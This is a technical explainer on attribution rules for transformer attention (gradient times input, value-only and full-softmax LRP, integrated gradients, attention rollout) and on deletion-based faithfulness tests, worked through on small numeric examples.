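# Faithfulness benchmarks for attribution rules in transformer attention

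## What do attribution methods try to explain in a transformer?

An attribution method takes one output of a trained neural network, such as a language model's score for a particular next word, and assigns each part of the input a number for its share in that output. The parts are usually words or word fragments in a text, and pixels or small patches in an image. People use these numbers to find out what a prediction was based on, such as whether a classifier of film reviews used the adjectives or the director's name. Attribution is harder in transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models and many image classifiers, because their central operation is attention. In attention, a word can matter for what it contributes to the result or for how it changes the contribution of other words. Methods differ in whether they give a word credit for the second effect.

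### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a text and patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two blocks that read from the residual stream, a running vector at every position, and add their results to it. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores of all candidate next tokens. An attribution usually explains one of these logits.

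Some parts of the layer affect how credit passes back through it. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input, so part of a token's information reaches the next layer without passing through attention. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scaling (models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean). A plain feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function to a single projection of the vector, while a gated one applies the function to one of two projections and then multiplies them together.

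Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention at issue here. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors entering one head. The head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and then computes

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

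where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^\top$ scores every pair of positions by how well the query at one matches the key at the other. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one. Entry $A_{ij}$ is then the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and the head's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of value vectors, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. In a model that writes from left to right, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero.

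### Two ways for a token to matter

The token vectors enter this average twice. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, observe that the output depends on a token explicitly, through the vector that the head averages, and again through the weights, which are themselves a function of the tokens. A small change to the input therefore changes the output by

$$\delta o_i \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\,\delta v_j}_{\text{value path}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \delta A_{ij}\, v_j}_{\text{query-key path}}.$$

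Along the value path, a token changes the content while the weights stay put. Along the query-key path it changes where attention goes.

The unfinished sentence "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Lima, so a letter to Ben should go to" should continue with "Lima". In a simplified picture, one attention head at the last position retrieves this answer. The value vector at "Lima" carries the city's name to the output. Earlier layers have copied the second "Ben" into the query at the last position, and the match between query and key raises the attention weight on "Lima" and lowers the weight on "Oslo". If the second "Ben" were "Anna", the answer would be "Oslo", even though both city names would have the same value vectors as before. In a left-to-right model, a later word cannot affect earlier positions. Attribution methods differ in how much of the score for "Lima" they assign to the second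 "Ben". At this head, a method that follows only the value path assigns it none, while a method that also follows the query-key path assigns it some and needs a rule for how much.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the two routes as separate circuits. They imagine running the model once to record the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified attention-only models they study, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, which is easy to split into shares. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) also distinguishes the query-key circuit, which determines where a head reads, from the output-value circuit, which determines what it moves from there. The paper calls the query-key half "already legible" because anyone can plot an attention map. The map does show where the head reads, but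 not which tokens made it read there.

Attention weights and the value path are easy to separate within one head but harder to separate across layers. Information that a head moves along its value path can enter the queries and keys of a head in the next layer, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition and K-composition. A rule that freezes the attention weights in every layer therefore gives earlier heads no credit for their effect on where later heads attend.

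The query-key path also has a peculiarity that affects any method built on gradients. Let $s_{ik}$ be the score of token $k$ before the softmax. Differentiating the weighted average gives

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ik}\,(v_k - o_i),$$

so raising a token's score pulls the output towards that token's value vector. Now suppose the head has put nearly all its weight on "Lima". The output almost equals the value vector of "Lima", every other weight is close to zero, and the derivative nearly vanishes for all tokens. Yet swapping "Ben" for "Anna" would still overturn the answer. A local derivative can miss the influence of a word that has already settled where attention goes.

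### From gradients to relevance propagation

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state the task formally. Given an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and a chosen output $f(x)$, find the contribution $R_i$ of each $x_i$; the literature calls this number an attribution or a relevance. They use a small financial model in which capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, measure sensitivity: an extra unit does far more good in $x_2$. But an investor who put 1,000 into $x_1$ and 50 into $x_2$ owes 1,050 of the final capital to $x_1$ and only 500 to $x_2$. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives exactly these shares. This is the method of gradient times input,

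$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

and for a token, whose input is a whole vector, it becomes the dot product of the embedding with the gradient at that embedding.

An attribution method satisfies conservation if its attributions add up to the model's output, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$. Some methods satisfy a variant in which the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline input, such as all zeros. Gradient times input satisfies conservation for a linear model without a constant term, but it can fail badly for other models. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, it gives each variable 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Attention multiplies weights by values, so the same double counting can occur there. In LayerNorm, the total is too small instead. Doubling a vector leaves its normalized version practically unchanged, so the attributions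 that gradient times input passes back through the layer add up to almost zero. Ali and colleagues identify attention heads and LayerNorm as the two components that significantly break conservation in a transformer.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, built conservation into the procedure itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets the relevance of the output to $f(x)$ and hands it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input, keeping the total constant along the way. For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, a standard recipe is the epsilon rule:

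$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

Each input receives a part of $R_j$ in proportion to what it added to $z_j$, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −1 to a unit with no bias, so that $z_j = 2$. If the unit's relevance is 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1; if its relevance is 10, they receive 15 and −5. A bias $b_j$ also takes a proportional share, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs a little more, so in practice the inputs' shares don't sum exactly to $R_j$. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the relevances of the input tokens add up exactly to the logit only when all biases are zero, so zeroing the biases is a handy way to check an implementation.

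Bach and colleagues show that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible attribution. They describe a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For contributions of 3 and −1, the rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the correct output of 2, but the second input gets positive credit even though it lowered the output.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule and gradient times input agree in networks whose only non-linearity is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That result does not cover transformers, because the softmax, the product $AV$, the normalization and the gates are not linear layers. An attribution method therefore needs a rule for how relevance passes through each of them. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, whereas *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024)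 also sends relevance into the weights and on to the queries and keys.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against judging these choices by whether the heat map makes sense. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. An explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

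Some researchers argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. For much the same reason, there is no set of correct explanations to test against. Achtibat and colleagues therefore score faithfulness and plausibility separately. To test faithfulness, they replace tokens with a baseline value and track the model's output. To test plausibility, they check whether relevance falls on the words that a question-answering dataset marks as the answer. They acknowledge that this check assumes the model relies only on the marked words, which is not entirely accurate.

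A researcher with a model's weights can compute every intermediate number, but none of those numbers is "the share of token 5". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. From the baseline $(0,0)$, each variable receives one half. From the baseline $(1,0)$, $x_2$ receives everything. Setting either variable to zero removes the whole output, which suggests full credit for both. These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. "Ben" and "Lima" are related in roughly the same way as $x_1$ and $x_2$, since the answer depends on both.

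Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, though a method that gave the entire score for "Lima" to an inert comma would be wrong by any of these standards. They also cite evidence that methods often disagree substantially in practice. In a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

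The function a network computes and the input it receives may not be enough to determine the right attributions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) built two small networks whose outputs match on every input. Integrated gradients gave both networks the same attributions, but the version of LRP they tested did not, which they count as a defect in LRP. Whether it is a defect seems to depend on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who cares only about how outputs depend on inputs should want identical attributions. But how credit divides between the value path and the query-key path is a question about the internal computation, which can differ between networks with the same outputs.

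Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. Some delete tokens and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies, and others build tasks in which the important tokens are known in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests of heat maps assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption the letter to Ben violates. They also ask for a graded notion of faithfulness that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

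On faithfulness tests, Ali and colleagues report the best results in most of their tasks for a rule that cuts the query-key path, while Achtibat and colleagues report the best scores for a rule that follows it. Which pathway raises the scores when it is included and the rest of the method stays the same? And are the scores good enough grounds for choosing between rules, or do they favor some rules for reasons that have little to do with what the model used?

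## How does each rule pass credit back through an attention layer?

The rules differ mainly in how they pass credit back through three operations: the product of attention weights and values, the softmax, and the product of queries and keys. A single head applied to two tokens includes all three and is small enough to work out by hand.

In this two-token example, the head sits at one position and has the single number $q = 1$ as its query. The two tokens it reads have keys $k_1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $k_2 = 0$, and values $v_1 = 4$ and $v_2 = 2$. Without any scaling, the scores are $s_1 = qk_1 = \ln 3$ and $s_2 = qk_2 = 0$. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is

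$$o = 0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 2 = 3.5 .$$

If this output is the logit to explain, a rule has 3.5 units of credit to divide among two values, two keys and the query. In a full model, linear layers compute all five from token vectors, and each token gets the credit assigned to its own query, key and value. If both scores were zero, the head would weight the tokens equally and output 3, so the scores add 0.5. This is a rough estimate of how much credit the query-key path could receive.

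### Gradient times input

The derivative of the output with respect to each value is that value's attention weight. Multiplying the weights by the values gives 3.0 and 0.5, which already add up to 3.5. But the gradient also passes back through the softmax. By the formula $\partial o/\partial s_i = A_i(v_i - o)$, the derivatives for the two scores are 0.375 and −0.375. The query and the key of token 1 each get $0.375 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.41$, while the key of token 2 gets nothing because it is zero. The total is 4.32.

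Ali and colleagues proved that this mismatch is a general one. In the notation of the example, the query's share is

$$q\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial q} = \sum_i s_i A_i (v_i - o) = \operatorname{Cov}_A(s, v),$$

the covariance between scores and values when one draws token $i$ with probability $A_i$. The keys together receive the same amount again. The attributions therefore miss the output by twice the covariance, here $2 \times 0.412$. The main proposition assumes that scores and token vectors average to zero under the attention weights, but the general equation in the paper's appendix does without that assumption and gives the same excess for the two-token example.

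The covariance is positive when higher scores go with higher values and negative when they go with lower ones. Ali and colleagues conclude that gradient times input may over- or underrepresent some heads. They also checked the totals on two trained models. In one, a classifier of handwritten digits, the summed attributions were almost anticorrelated with the output they should have added up to. Attention causes only part of this mismatch, since LayerNorm also breaks conservation.

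Some comparisons score each token by the size of its gradient vector alone, which measures sensitivity and can't be negative. This score can differ a lot from gradient times input. For example, the key of token 2 has a derivative of −0.375, the same size as token 1's, but gradient times input gives it zero.

### The value-only rule

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a linear layer from values to outputs, and the standard LRP recipe for linear layers applies:

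$$R_{v_i} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\, v_i}{o_j}\, R_{o_j}, \qquad R_Q = R_K = 0 ,$$

where $j$ runs over the positions that read token $i$. In the example, the values get 3.0 and 0.5, and the keys and the query get nothing. The total is exactly 3.5.

A single command, `detach()`, is enough to implement this formula. It makes the software treat the weights as constants when it computes gradients, so gradient times input on the altered model gives the value-only result. The same command holds LayerNorm's standard deviation constant. The model's output doesn't change, and the backward pass takes slightly less compute. Ali and colleagues also support the rule with earlier work on LSTMs, an older type of network with multiplicative gates. In that work, giving all the credit to the gated signal and none to the gate had a theoretical justification and beat gradient-based methods.

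Attention still affects the result, because a token with a higher weight gets more credit for its value. But the rule gives no credit for causing the weight. It credits the values with the extra 0.5 that selective attention adds to the output, although that 0.5 would disappear if the query were zero.

According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations, including the original version, applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. Two papers that report results for "LRP" may therefore handle layers outside attention differently as well.

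### The full-softmax rule

Achtibat and colleagues object that holding the attention weights constant leaves queries and keys without any attribution. They say this reduces faithfulness and makes it impossible to explain what happens inside the attention module. Their rule passes credit back in three steps.

The output of a head is $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, where $p$ runs over the components of the value vector. The rule divides the relevance of $O_{jp}$ among the terms of this sum in proportion to their size, then splits each term's share equally between its two factors:

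$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}} .$$

Without the 2 in the denominator, each factor would get the full amount and the total relevance would double. The paper derives the equal split in two ways. One uses Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could switch on from zero. A product stays at zero until its last factor switches on, and each factor comes last equally often, so the shares are equal. The other uses a Taylor expansion, which first gives every factor the whole product. Subtracting the surplus evenly from the factors then leaves each with an equal share. In the example, the values get 1.5 and 0.25, and so do the attention weights.

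The next step takes the relevance of the weights back through the softmax. The derivative of weight $A_j$ with respect to score $s_i$ is $A_j(\delta_{ij} - A_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Each score receives relevance from each weight in proportion to its linear contribution:

$$R_{s_i} = \sum_j s_i\,\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_i}\,\frac{R_{A_j}}{A_j} = s_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_j R_{A_j}\Big).$$

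For token 1 this is $\ln 3 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.75) \approx 0.21$, and for token 2 it is zero. The last step splits a score's relevance equally between query and key, so token 1's query and key each get about 0.10. The inputs receive 1.96 in total, and the remaining 1.54 goes to a bias term that belongs to no token.

Arras and colleagues showed that this rule, too, is gradient times input on an altered model, in which every product passes back half its usual gradient. Within one head, the values therefore get half the plain gradient, and the query and keys get a quarter. So although the full-softmax rule follows the query-key path, it gives that path less weight relative to the values than the plain gradient does.

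The halving compounds with depth. If a word's content passes through the values of three successive heads, the full-softmax rule gives that route an eighth of the credit that the value-only rule would, while content that stays in the residual stream loses no credit. The two rules can therefore rank tokens differently even when no credit passes back through queries and keys. The equal split also depends on how a program groups its multiplications, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate with a product of three numbers in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

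Outside attention, the rules handle normalization the same way. Achtibat and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, which they derive from a Taylor expansion around zero. The rules differ in gated feed-forward layers. The full-softmax method halves relevance at the gate, while the value-only baseline in the same paper treats the non-linear factor as a constant and passes all the relevance through the other factor.

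For image models, Achtibat and colleagues add a change that has nothing to do with attention. Gradients in these models are noisy, so in most linear layers they replace the epsilon rule with the gamma rule, which boosts positive contributions. For a unit with a positive output $z_j$ and contributions $z_{ij}$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j ,$$

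where $z^+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. For the earlier unit with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ passes back 2.4 and −0.4 instead of 3 and −1. A larger $\gamma$ brings the negative share closer to zero. For users who care about speed, the paper even recommends skipping the softmax in image models, as the value-only rule does, because the softmax adds to the noise.

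### The dispute over conservation

Whether the full-softmax rule conserves relevance depends on how one counts the 1.54 units in the bias term. Achtibat and colleagues follow the original LRP convention of treating a bias as another input, so they count this relevance as preserved. Arras and colleagues say the same step does not conserve relevance between the softmax's outputs and inputs.

Achtibat and colleagues argue for the bias term because the softmax outputs $1/N$ for every token when all $N$ scores are zero, and none of the scores explains that output. They accept strict conservation for normalization and multiplication, which return zero for an input of zero. In the example, a linear expansion at the actual scores divides the weight of 0.75 into 0.206 from the score of token 1 and a constant of 0.544, and the weight of 0.25 into −0.206 from the same score and a constant of 0.456.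 Both constants are close to the default weight of one half, which fits the argument well.

Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced the totals to match, either by spreading the bias evenly over the scores or by passing each weight's relevance directly to its score. Both methods can give relevance to a score of zero. Such a score is usually a sum of positive and negative terms that cancel, and the next step divides each term by that sum, so the resulting relevances can become extremely large. For one question about Mount Everest given to Llama 2, the value-only and full-softmax rules gave relevances between −4 and 4, while the earlier methods gave values up to $10^{15}$ in size.

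Leaving the constant out of the calculation can also give relevance the wrong sign. A higher score for token 1 lowers the weight of token 2, so the relevance that token 1's score receives from that weight should be negative. It is −0.21 under the full-softmax rule but +0.25 without the constant. The value-only rule avoids all of these problems because it passes no relevance through the softmax, but for the same reason it assigns none to the query.

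You et al. reverse the argument about $1/N$. They write that when all scores are equal, the uniform weights reflect default behavior and not evidence from the input, yet LRP spreads relevance evenly across the inputs. This objection seems stronger against the versions that distribute the bias, because the full-softmax formula multiplies by the score, so a score of zero receives no relevance.

The rule works less well when scores are equal but not zero. Adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but changes the relevance of the scores from 0.21 and 0 to 0.39 and −0.19. Keys that share a component would shift the scores in this way. Gradient times input has the same weakness.

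You and colleagues also object to the linear expansion itself. A derivative at the actual scores describes small changes, but removing a token can change a score by a large amount. Integrated gradients (IG) is meant to address this problem.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a one-variable function to show how a local derivative can fail. Let $f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. IG adds up gradients along the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

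$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The paper also argues for the method from axioms. Methods that integrate gradients along a path are the only ones that always satisfy four conditions: attributions sum to the change in output, functionally identical networks get identical attributions, irrelevant inputs get zero, and attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Among these methods, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

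On the two-token example with a baseline of zero, the query, keys and values all grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The score of token 1 is then $\alpha^2 \ln 3$, and its weight rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.75 at the end, with an average of 0.588. Its value gets $4 \times 0.588 \approx 2.35$, and the value of token 2 gets $2 \times 0.412 \approx 0.82$. The query and the key of token 1 get

$$2\ln 3\int_0^1 \alpha^2 A_1(\alpha)\big(1 - A_1(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha \approx 0.16$$

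each, where $A_1(\alpha)$ is the weight of token 1 at that point on the path. Together these make 3.5, apart from rounding. Token 2 gets more than under the value-only rule because IG also counts the early part of the path, where the head attends to both tokens almost equally.

For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests the zero embedding vector as the baseline and recommends checking that the model's output there is close to zero. The points between this baseline and the input are scaled-down embeddings that correspond to no actual words, so the method partly explains how the model behaves on inputs it has never seen. It also needs 20 to 300 gradient calls, according to the paper, while the LRP rules need one backward pass.

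### When attention settles on one token

The softmax has flat regions much like the one in the ReLU example, and the head that had settled on "Lima" was in one. The derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own score is $A_i(1 - A_i)$, which is largest at a weight of one half. To see how each rule reacts, we can change the key of token 1 from $\ln 3$ to $\ln 99$, which makes the weights 0.99 and 0.01 and the output 3.98. The scores now matter more, since they add 0.98 to the output of 3 that equal weights would give, but the derivative of the weight has fallen from 0.19 to 0.01.

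| Rule | Values (weights 0.75, 0.25) | Query and keys (weights 0.75, 0.25) | Values (weights 0.99, 0.01) | Query and keys (weights 0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.50 | 0.82 | 3.98 | 0.18 |
| Value-only | 3.50 | 0 | 3.98 | 0 |
| Full-softmax | 1.75 | 0.21 | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| IG from zero | 3.18 | 0.32 | 3.50 | 0.48 |

As attention becomes more selective, gradient times input and the full-softmax rule give the query-key path less credit, while IG gives it more. The selective version of the example also weakens the case for the bias term. If the bias represented only the default weights of one half, it would receive 1.5 units in both versions. It receives 1.54 in the original version but 1.94 in the selective one. The extra 0.44 comes from error in the linear expansion and should have been credited to the scores.

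Achtibat and colleagues note that, in the extreme case of this saturation, the bias captures all the relevance that reaches the softmax. They consider this harmless within attention because the other half of the relevance still reaches the values, much as it does under the value-only rule. For a softmax at the end of a classifier, which has no value path, they suggest flattening the distribution by raising the temperature, which divides the softmax inputs. Within attention, the value path does keep relevance flowing to earlier layers, but it doesn't restore the relevance that the query loses to the bias.

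The effect can build up over many layers. Sridhar and Johansen (2026) argue in *Echo* that every softmax attention layer narrows the gradient passing back through it, and that a single layer with very concentrated attention can restrict the gradient to all earlier layers. Their argument is about training, but gradient attribution uses the same backward pass. Residual connections bypass each attention block, so this narrowing mostly affects credit that has to go through attention.

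### Rollout and its gradient-weighted version

Methods built on attention maps start from the weights themselves. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, observed that raw attention becomes hard to interpret in higher layers, where every position already mixes information from many tokens. Attention rollout tracks this mixing. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, adds the identity matrix for the residual connection, and rescales so that each row sums to one. It then multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

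$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

Each entry of the product is a sum over all routes from an input token to a final position. Each route contributes the weights along it, multiplied together.

In the two-token example, rollout gives the tokens 0.375 and 0.125 and leaves 0.5 with the position that attends to them. Rollout doesn't use the values 4 and 2, so swapping them wouldn't change the map. The map also doesn't depend on which logit is being explained. Rollout uses the weights that the queries and keys produced, but it gives the query no credit for producing them, so it doesn't follow the query-key path either.

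Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions and that, without a correction, it favors the earliest tokens in left-to-right models because more positions can attend to them.

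*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads influence, not of how the hidden vectors evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout reflects a transformer's routing more directly than gradient-based substitutes do, but acknowledges that rollout doesn't distinguish between classes.

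Gradients can make the map specific to a class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the chosen output $y$ with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero, average over heads and add the result to a running matrix that starts as the identity:

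$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\odot A\right)^{\!+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads. The rule weights attention by gradients because there is evidence that heads differ in importance, so a simple average distorts the map. It removes negative products because plain rollout accumulates evidence for and against a class without distinguishing them.

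The derivative of the example's output with respect to an attention weight is the value behind it. Gradient times attention is therefore $0.75 \times 4 = 3.0$ and $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, exactly the value-only result. The query gets nothing, because the derivative stops at the weight and doesn't continue into the softmax that produced it. For one head with positive contributions, then, the two methods are the same. They come apart in how they treat negative contributions, heads and layers:

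- If the value of token 2 were −2, the value-only rule would give it −0.5, and gradient-weighted rollout would give it 0. If one head contributed 3 and another −3, the value-only rule would let them cancel, while gradient-weighted rollout would report an average of 1.5.
- With two layers, the running matrix becomes $I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$. The gradient for the lower layer has already come back through the upper layer, including its softmax, so some of the query-key path enters here. The last term then multiplies by the upper layer's weights and gradients again.

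This last term makes the result depend on the scale of the output. Suppose token 1 gets 0.3 from routes with one attention step, while token 2 gets 0.1 from one-step routes and 0.1 from two-step routes. Token 1 leads by 0.3 to 0.2. Tripling the logit triples every gradient and multiplies the two-step product by nine, so token 2 now leads by 1.2 to 0.9. Under the other gradient-based rules and the LRP rules, all attributions would triple and keep their order. Achtibat and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier version that used LRP relevances in place of the raw attention weights. They argue that its scores approximate a mean of squared relevance rather than relevance itself.

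Chefer and colleagues also extended the method to models in which one sequence attends to another, such as a translation model whose output words attend to the source sentence. They rescale the accumulated self-attention so that each row sums to one before combining it with the cross-attention. Without this rescaling, the gradients would make the accumulated self-attention small compared with the identity matrix, and each token would seem to depend almost entirely on itself.

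Neither kind of rollout divides the output among the inputs. Ali and colleagues compared total attributions with outputs on a sentiment model and found that conservation failed for both. The table below lists how each rule treats the two paths and which formal properties it has. "Class-specific" means that the attribution depends on which output is being explained.

| Rule | Value path | Query-key path | Conserves | Class-specific | Can be negative |
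|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value-only | Yes | No | Yes, apart from biases | Yes | Yes |
| Full-softmax | Yes, with half the credit | Yes, after the bias takes its share | Only if the softmax bias counts | Yes | Yes |
| Attention rollout | No, ignores the values | No, takes the weights as given | No | No | No |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Yes, positive part only | Only through gradients from later layers | No | Yes | No |
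| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes, relative to the baseline | Yes | Yes |

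## How do deletion tests turn an explanation into a score?

Most comparisons between attribution rules rely on deletion tests, which remove the tokens that an attribution ranks highly. If the prediction really depended on those tokens, the output should fall quickly without them. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked out the general form of the test for images. Later papers often call it pixel-flipping. For one input, it goes as follows:

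1. Compute the attributions for the chosen output and sort the tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record the output.
3. Replace the first token in the ranking with something that carries no information, such as a vector of zeros, and record the output again.
4. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier removals in place, until none of the original tokens remain.
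5. Average the recorded outputs.

This average is essentially the area under the curve that plots the output against the share of tokens removed. A benchmark repeats this on many inputs and averages the results. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

The order in the list is most relevant first, or MoRF. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area is better. Least relevant first, or LeRF, goes through the same ranking from the bottom. There the curve should stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of its $n$ tokens are gone, the two areas and the area between the curves are

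$$A_{\text{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big), \qquad A_{\text{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big), \qquad \Delta = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}} .$$

Some papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), describe the test using only the MoRF area. Samek and colleagues report the average drop from the intact output, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a complete curve, the AOPC equals $f(x) - A_{\text{MoRF}}$.

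### A worked curve

Suppose a model has three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed, and its output is $f = 3a + 2b - c$. With all three present, the output is 4. The correct ranking is $a$, $b$, $c$, with $c$ last because it lowers the output.

| Features removed | MoRF: $a$, then $b$, then $c$ | LeRF: $c$, then $b$, then $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
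| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 3 |

The area between the curves is 2. An attribution that wrongly ranked $b$ above $a$ would have a MoRF curve of 4, 2, −1, 0 and a LeRF curve of 4, 5, 2, 0. Their means are 1.25 and 2.75, so the area falls to 1.5.

For any model that simply adds up its features, with weight $w_i$ for the feature at position $r_i$ in the ranking, the difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i w_i\,(n + 1 - 2r_i).$$

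The top and bottom of the ranking therefore count most, and the exact middle doesn't count. Swapping two adjacent features changes the score by $2/(n+1)$ times the difference between their weights. That is half the difference in the three-feature model, but only about 0.4 percent of it in a passage of 512 tokens. So if two rules' scores differ greatly on long texts, the rules must order many tokens differently or give a few important tokens very different ranks.

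The score depends only on how the attributions rank the tokens. In the two-token example, gradient times input, the value-only rule, the full-softmax rule and integrated gradients all assign different amounts to the query and keys. But all four rank token 1 first, token 2 second and the token that supplies the query last, so a deletion test would give them identical scores.

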